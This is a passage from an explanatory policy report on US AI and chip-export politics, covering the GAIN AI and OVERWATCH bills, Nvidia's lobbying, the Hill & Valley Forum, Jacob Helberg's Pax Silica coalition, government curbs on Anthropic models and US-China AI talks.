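Banks had a specific constraint in mind. His GAIN AI Act would put American buyers first, in roughly these steps:

1. A chipmaker that wants to export advanced AI chips must certify that American customers had the chance to buy them first.
2. It must also have filled its outstanding American orders.
3. It then needs a government licence to sell the chips to China or another "country of concern".

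Accounts differ on how widely the first two steps apply. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described them as covering foreign sales in general. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) said the bill would not restrict exports to allies, and Bloomberg Law also described it as applying to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared the act would undercut plans to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with recent chip deals with China. The Senate passed the defence bill on October 9 by 77 votes to 20 with GAIN still in it. The vote is weak evidence of support for GAIN itself, because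 the measure was one item in a bundle of supposedly uncontroversial amendments.

In December, negotiators left it out of the final text, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported. Lawfare attributes the decision to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Banks had introduced a separate version in November, and at the 2026 forum he urged Congress to pass it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

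Banks says that the January rule on H200 chips adopted GAIN's main principles, which is partly true. The rule allows sales only if the United States has enough supply, a condition that resembles GAIN's first two steps. But the administration attached that condition to a policy that made sales to China easier to approve.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues that chip sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition and force them to improve. He also has a large financial interest in those sales. On a 2025 earnings call, he complained that the $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed" to American firms, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

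The argument about dependence is reasonable, but the benefits of dependence would take years to arrive, while a chip adds to a Chinese developer's computing power as soon as it is installed. American companies' lead in computing power is a large part of the reason they lead in models. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese buyers could not get enough good chips at home, so a ban would hurt them now. In the longer run, the effect of a ban depends on how much faster Chinese chipmakers would improve under it than in competition with Nvidia, which is very hard to measure.

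In opposing GAIN, Nvidia said that its sales abroad "do not deprive US customers of anything" (Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*). If so, Nvidia would pass the domestic-first test easily, and the test would add little beyond paperwork and delay. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a stronger objection. The act would cover even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, so a company that had followed the rules would face new ones on the same product.

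Both sides appealed to the race with China. Nvidia accused GAIN's supporters of trying to "surrender America's chance to lead in AI", and Banks said the bill would help America beat China. That appeal can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which policy would keep America ahead.

### How Congress returned to chip limits

In July 2026 Banks got a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's next defence bill. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply. GAIN put the duty to prove this on chipmakers instead.

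A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Before Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, the administration blocked Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits were necessary.

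Many in Congress disagreed. On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) pointed out that Huang had long assured the public that nobody was diverting his chips to China. He now acknowledged that smugglers were.

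The same day, Scott agreed to add OVERWATCH and two related bills to the final defence package. One of the related bills would require tracking of exported chips, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Nvidia had said days earlier that it would support limits set by Congress. Banks was unimpressed and told Huang that the company had spent $5 million fighting GAIN. Congress had not voted on the final package as of December 5, but the forum's hawks were closer to winning than they had been in March.

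### Does China have AI only through distillation?

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, shared the stage with Banks in 2026 and made the much broader claim that AI was "an American birthright" and that the Chinese "only have it from distillation attacks".

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. People call it an attack when the developer does it on a large scale against the wishes of the stronger model's owner.

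Distillation could well help explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely. A gap of about three months is roughly what one would expect if Chinese developers trained each new model on the outputs of the latest American one, but the gap would be much the same if they were simply good at their work and somewhat short of chips.

The word "only" is much harder to defend. A company still needs a capable base model, a lot of computing power and skilled engineers to learn much from another model's outputs. DeepSeek's published method for R1 also relied heavily on having the model attempt maths and coding problems and rewarding answers that a program could check, a step that doesn't require outputs from an American model. And if copying were China's only source of AI, Congress should worry more about who can query American models than about who can buy American chips. Sankar nevertheless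 supported Banks's controls and wanted the country to "play offense" as well.

He also conceded that the Chinese had a "marginal advantage" because they were more practical about using AI, while American labs were obsessed with artificial general intelligence. That advantage may be more than marginal if AI's value comes mainly from widespread use.

### Trae Stephens on government and technology

Responsible Statecraft found politicians at the 2026 forum keen to reduce regulation. Trae Stephens, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, was less keen. He rejected both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley, and complained that the government "isn't legislating much of anything at all". He urged officials to consider how to use technology rather than control it. His model for government and industry working together was the Second World War, when Franklin Roosevelt enlisted Ford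 to build more than 18,000 bombers. Helberg had cited the same war in 2024 to defend companies that profit from national security.

His speech appeared to concern a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic did not want them used for mass surveillance or for lethal weapons that strike without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, which cut it off from military contractors. Stephens said companies could refuse to work with the government, but that there was "no moral neutrality" in doing so, and that the country's character would change once the government gave in to technology companies' demands.

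In that quarrel he defended the state's authority over its suppliers, which is very different from supporting safety rules for AI. That position also suits a company that sells weapons to the state. Others in the lobby thought the Pentagon had gone too far. An executive at a venture firm said companies would "be speaking a little louder" under another administration.

### The Iran war and public worry

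The day before the 2026 event, Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley’s DC Summit Shadowed by AI Concerns, War in Iran* (2026) predicted that public concern about AI's economic effects and its use in the Iran war would test the speakers. None of the 25 sessions dealt with the war, even though the military was using Palantir's Maven system, which included Claude, to help choose targets. By then 166 lawmakers had asked in letters whether AI had played a part in a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 180 children.

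The war came up in passing. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was optimistic about a lasting peace because Gulf states "can't have neighbors that lob missiles into their data centers". Sankar called the war "the ultimate exercise" and wanted the Pentagon to field 154 versions of a cheap attack drone to see which ten worked best. In the lobby, the founder of a weapons company worried that sending munitions to the Middle East would weaken deterrence in the Pacific. China remained the main adversary for him and many others there.

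Sankar dismissed the fear of mass unemployment as an example of the "pathology" he saw in American thinking about AI. Huang had been franker in his 2025 talk, where, according to a TBPN host's recollection, he said that AI would create some jobs, destroy others, and change everybody's.

### Who runs the forum, and the claim about bills

Helberg had been at the State Department for five months when the 2026 forum met. The forum's website credits the event to the Hill & Valley Forum Foundation, but the press release still listed Helberg first among the founders, with his government title, alongside Garrett and Asparouhov, who remained private investors. It is unclear whether he took part, since the release did not list him among the newly announced speakers and neither Munis nor Responsible Statecraft mentions him on stage. Even if he stayed away, the forum used a serving official's name to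 promote an event where companies seek government business.

Garrett claimed that every forum before 2025 led to at least one piece of legislation. Helberg made a similar claim to TBPN, saying there had not been a single year without legislation "as a direct result of people having conversations here", but he named no bill. The best candidates are the TikTok law, which other people wrote, and the extra money for the Defense Innovation Unit, for which Helberg is the only source. The 2024 forum has no obvious candidate.

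The later forums also add little support for the claim. In his 2025 speech, recorded on the forum's own podcast (Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett, 2025, *Senator Bill Hagerty*), Senator Bill Hagerty promoted the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, and became law that July. But the head of the financial technology company Plaid told TBPN on the day of the forum that the bill was already moving. GAIN failed in 2025, and a version of OVERWATCH existed two months before the 2026 forum. Lawmakers clearly used the forum to promote their bills, but none of these cases shows that a conversation there produced one.

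## Helberg at the State Department

Helberg became under secretary of state for economic affairs on October 16, 2025. The job let him make policy from his book's ideas about the "hardware front," which covers the minerals, factories and chips behind AI. His main project there is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinates AI supply chains.

### From donor to under secretary

In the 2020 election Helberg raised money for Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat. In February 2024 he paid $100,000 to attend a gathering of Trump donors at Mar-a-Lago, according to the Revolving Door Project. He gave just under $2 million to Trump's campaign groups that year, including $100,000 from his consulting company. His husband, the investor Keith Rabois, gave about $360,000 to similar groups and another $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

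Trump chose Helberg for the State Department on December 10, 2024. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held his hearing in 2025. That September, while he waited to take office, he was advising the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to a caption in Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge* (2026). His donations probably helped his chances, but he had also served on the US-China Commission and written a book on the subject, so nobody can say how much the money mattered.

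The post gives him more say over AI diplomacy than over AI regulation. He can negotiate with other governments, instruct embassies and propose foreign aid for projects abroad. But the Commerce Department issues export licences for chips, and Congress has to approve the aid money. He cannot write safety rules for American developers. Nor can he override state AI laws, which he had wanted Congress to do.

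### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration begins with shared beliefs, such as that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable" to the signatories' economic security. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* summarises the commitments as joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technologies, in areas from minerals and energy to chips, software and shipping. The declaration is political and not a treaty, so a government that signed it and did nothing would break no law. Helberg told American embassies and consulates to turn the pledge into projects.

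Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. At a summit in Washington that opened on June 25, Helberg announced nine more members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, which brought the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a technology policy think tank, counted 25 members by August. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part but has not signed.

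Two further documents followed, and each has its own list of signatories.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Joint projects, shared investment, safeguards for sensitive technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI, and pro-growth policies over strict regulation |
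| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of key technologies and infrastructure, five working groups |

The AI Opportunity Statement is the closest of these to the forum's case against regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations" on AI. The race argument is usually about American rules, but foreign rules can also hinder American companies that want to sell abroad, so it makes sense for Helberg to seek lighter ones. But lighter rules would also help Chinese companies in the same markets unless governments kept those companies out.

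When Pax Silica launched, the State Department's spokesperson said it was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. But by August 2026 the department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15 at a retreat that Helberg convened. The text does not mention China. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that it covers both sensitive technology that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage and infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks.

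### The fund, the Philippine site and Panama

On March 26, 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund. The Revolving Door Project treats this money as already pledged, and reports that the fund is meant to invest $4 trillion in energy projects, minerals and chip supply chains. To reach that total, the fund would need other investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank and the state-owned investors Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, to contribute about $16,000 for every dollar of American aid.

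Even the $250 million depends on Congress. Bureaucracy Times, a small site that follows federal documents, reported in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) that it could not determine from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent by mid-November.

The largest planned project is an industrial site in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. In *Pax Silica*, a May 2026 interview on the technology podcast of the investors Guo and Gil (2026), Helberg described a 4,000-acre "forward deployed industrial base" that would concentrate on robotics, rare earths and critical minerals. Private companies would run commercially viable businesses there, whereas governments operate the infrastructure in China's Belt and Road programme. He hopes to copy the model elsewhere. When the hosts asked what would happen to his work under another president,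 he called the sites "evergreen systems", according to another summary of the episode, *Pax Silica*.

The State Department would hold the land as diplomatic property, which helps explain why the site is so contentious in the Philippines. Under the usual rules for embassies, such land still belongs to the host country, but local police can't enter without permission. A 4,000-acre factory zone on those terms would be very unusual.

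President Ferdinand Marcos Jr defended the project in his State of the Nation address in July, promising "quality jobs", while critics warned that it could erode Philippine sovereignty and displace farmers (Seth 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*). More than 70 organisations have since formed a network against it, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that it would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. In November the site was still a proposal.

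A smaller project in Panama has moved faster, at least on paper. At the June summit Helberg promised $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of AI goods through the country. It would check shipments cryptographically and use AI to estimate their risk, so that customs officers could let trusted cargo through and inspect the rest. The State Department invited applications on August 12 and closed them on August 20. Eight days is little time to design a customs system, so the schedule would favour companies that already had a plan. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the money.

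Helberg also announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University for engineers, entrepreneurs and managers. The State Department launched it on September 3 with an 83-second advertisement. Two days later, Ashley (2026), in *The State Department Just Started a "School." Except It Isn't a School*, found no classes, teachers or website, though it was too early to tell much about whether the programme would work.

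So far, Pax Silica has produced many more signatures than projects. Factories take years to build, so it would be unfair to expect any after twelve months. Public money is a better early test, and there is little sign of it yet. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

### Palantir, the funds and the ethics agreement

Critics first accused Helberg of a conflict of interest when he was both advising Palantir's chief executive and sitting on the US-China Commission. His commission seat gave him regular access to lawmakers, and Palantir sells to the Pentagon, which tends to spend more when Washington is worried about China. Palantir also sponsors the forum's annual event, according to the Revolving Door Project.

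During the TikTok campaign, Helberg said he had nothing to gain or lose from the bill. This is fair as far as Palantir is concerned, since it does not compete with TikTok. But it does not address the wider complaint that he advised Congress on rivalry with China while a company that benefits from that rivalry was paying him.

The second conflict, over his investments, is much larger. His 2025 financial disclosure has 1,614 entries for assets and income, worth between $112 million and more than $426 million. The range is wide because officials report values in bands. They must also include a spouse's assets, so much of this may belong to Rabois, a managing director at Khosla Ventures. The companies listed include Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Garrett's firm 137 Ventures, and Oracle, which later bought part of TikTok's American business.

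Helberg agreed to sell his Palantir shares, his best-known conflict of interest, within 90 days of his confirmation. They were worth between $100,001 and $250,000, at most about 0.2% of the disclosed total. He kept his interests in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, which have invested in OpenAI and many other AI companies. Around the time of his Senate hearing, Sludge's *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* reported that the couple planned to keep stakes in many companies that stood to benefit from his work.

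Federal law bars officials from taking part in particular matters, such as a contract or a grant, that would affect their own finances or their spouse's. They can usually still shape broad policy, even if a whole industry gains. Negotiating the Pax Silica Declaration is therefore probably permitted. Deciding which companies get land in the Philippines or money from the fund would be much riskier, because Founders Fund or Khosla Ventures might own part of an applicant. The Revolving Door Project documents the holdings but no decision Helberg made to benefit them, and it does not describe any promise by him to recuse himself.

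In 2024, Helberg defended wartime profits by arguing that the whole country had benefited. That argument could also justify Pax Silica as a policy, but it does not explain why someone with these investments should run it.

### The curbs on Anthropic's models

Helberg still talks about AI much as he did at the forum. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, he said that winning the AI race meant making the best technology, making American-led systems "the global default", and securing supply chains. He still expects solutions to come from industry rather than government. But in the summer of 2026 he defended a sudden government restriction on one of America's leading AI companies.

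In early June the Commerce Department, citing unspecified national security grounds, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic complied, and access returned three weeks later. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* connected the episode to a hacking incident linked to China and said the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable the models worldwide.

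Helberg defended the curbs in a July interview with the South China Morning Post (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*). He said they were meant to protect essential infrastructure in the United States and allied countries from cyberattacks, and that the administration had gone through a process to find "a sensible approach to releasing that technology".

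In 2024 Helberg complained that Washington was too concerned with containing AI's risks, and the Post reported that he was preparing an order to undo Biden's safety reviews. Two years later he praised a process in which officials decided how a company could safely release a model. He may have changed his mind as the models became better at hacking. He may also have been doing his job, since the later order came from another department and under secretaries rarely criticise their own administration in public.

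The two positions are compatible if one thinks the government should step in only when a specific danger appears, but that approach has drawbacks. Under a published rule, companies know in advance what they must test, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access on unspecified grounds. Three weeks is also several times longer than the three-to-six-day delay that Astral Codex Ten estimated state safety laws would cause, though a ban on some users need not slow the training of the next model.

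Decker (2026), who favors light regulation, called the restrictions heavy-handed in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, but blamed Anthropic for inviting them by lobbying for AI regulation and export controls.

The curbs also made Pax Silica harder to sell. When India joined in February, Helberg had said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He meant dependence on countries that use it for coercion. But if American systems become the global default, other countries will depend on Washington, and in June a ban on foreign nationals cut off users abroad, including those in friendly countries. Helberg responds to such worries by citing Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which he says built strong technology sectors on American products and "punch far above their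 weight". Both show what a country can gain from American technology, but they built those sectors while their access was secure.

### Talks with China

While Helberg was assembling a coalition without China, Trump was talking to China about AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. The dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Reports before the September talks named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the American lead, rather than anyone from the State Department.

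The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to meet again by November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement quoted there uses "AI" throughout.

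An incident channel could be useful if an AI system in one country attacked a network in the other and officials had to work out quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before that happens.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the United States had tightened its limits on AI chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

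That agreement bears on the race argument, which depends on China not holding back. Senator Todd Young made the same assumption when he argued for autonomous drones at the 2024 forum. If both countries keep humans in charge of such decisions, his reason no longer applies to China. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each target to switching the system on, and the promise would be very hard to verify, since the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets.
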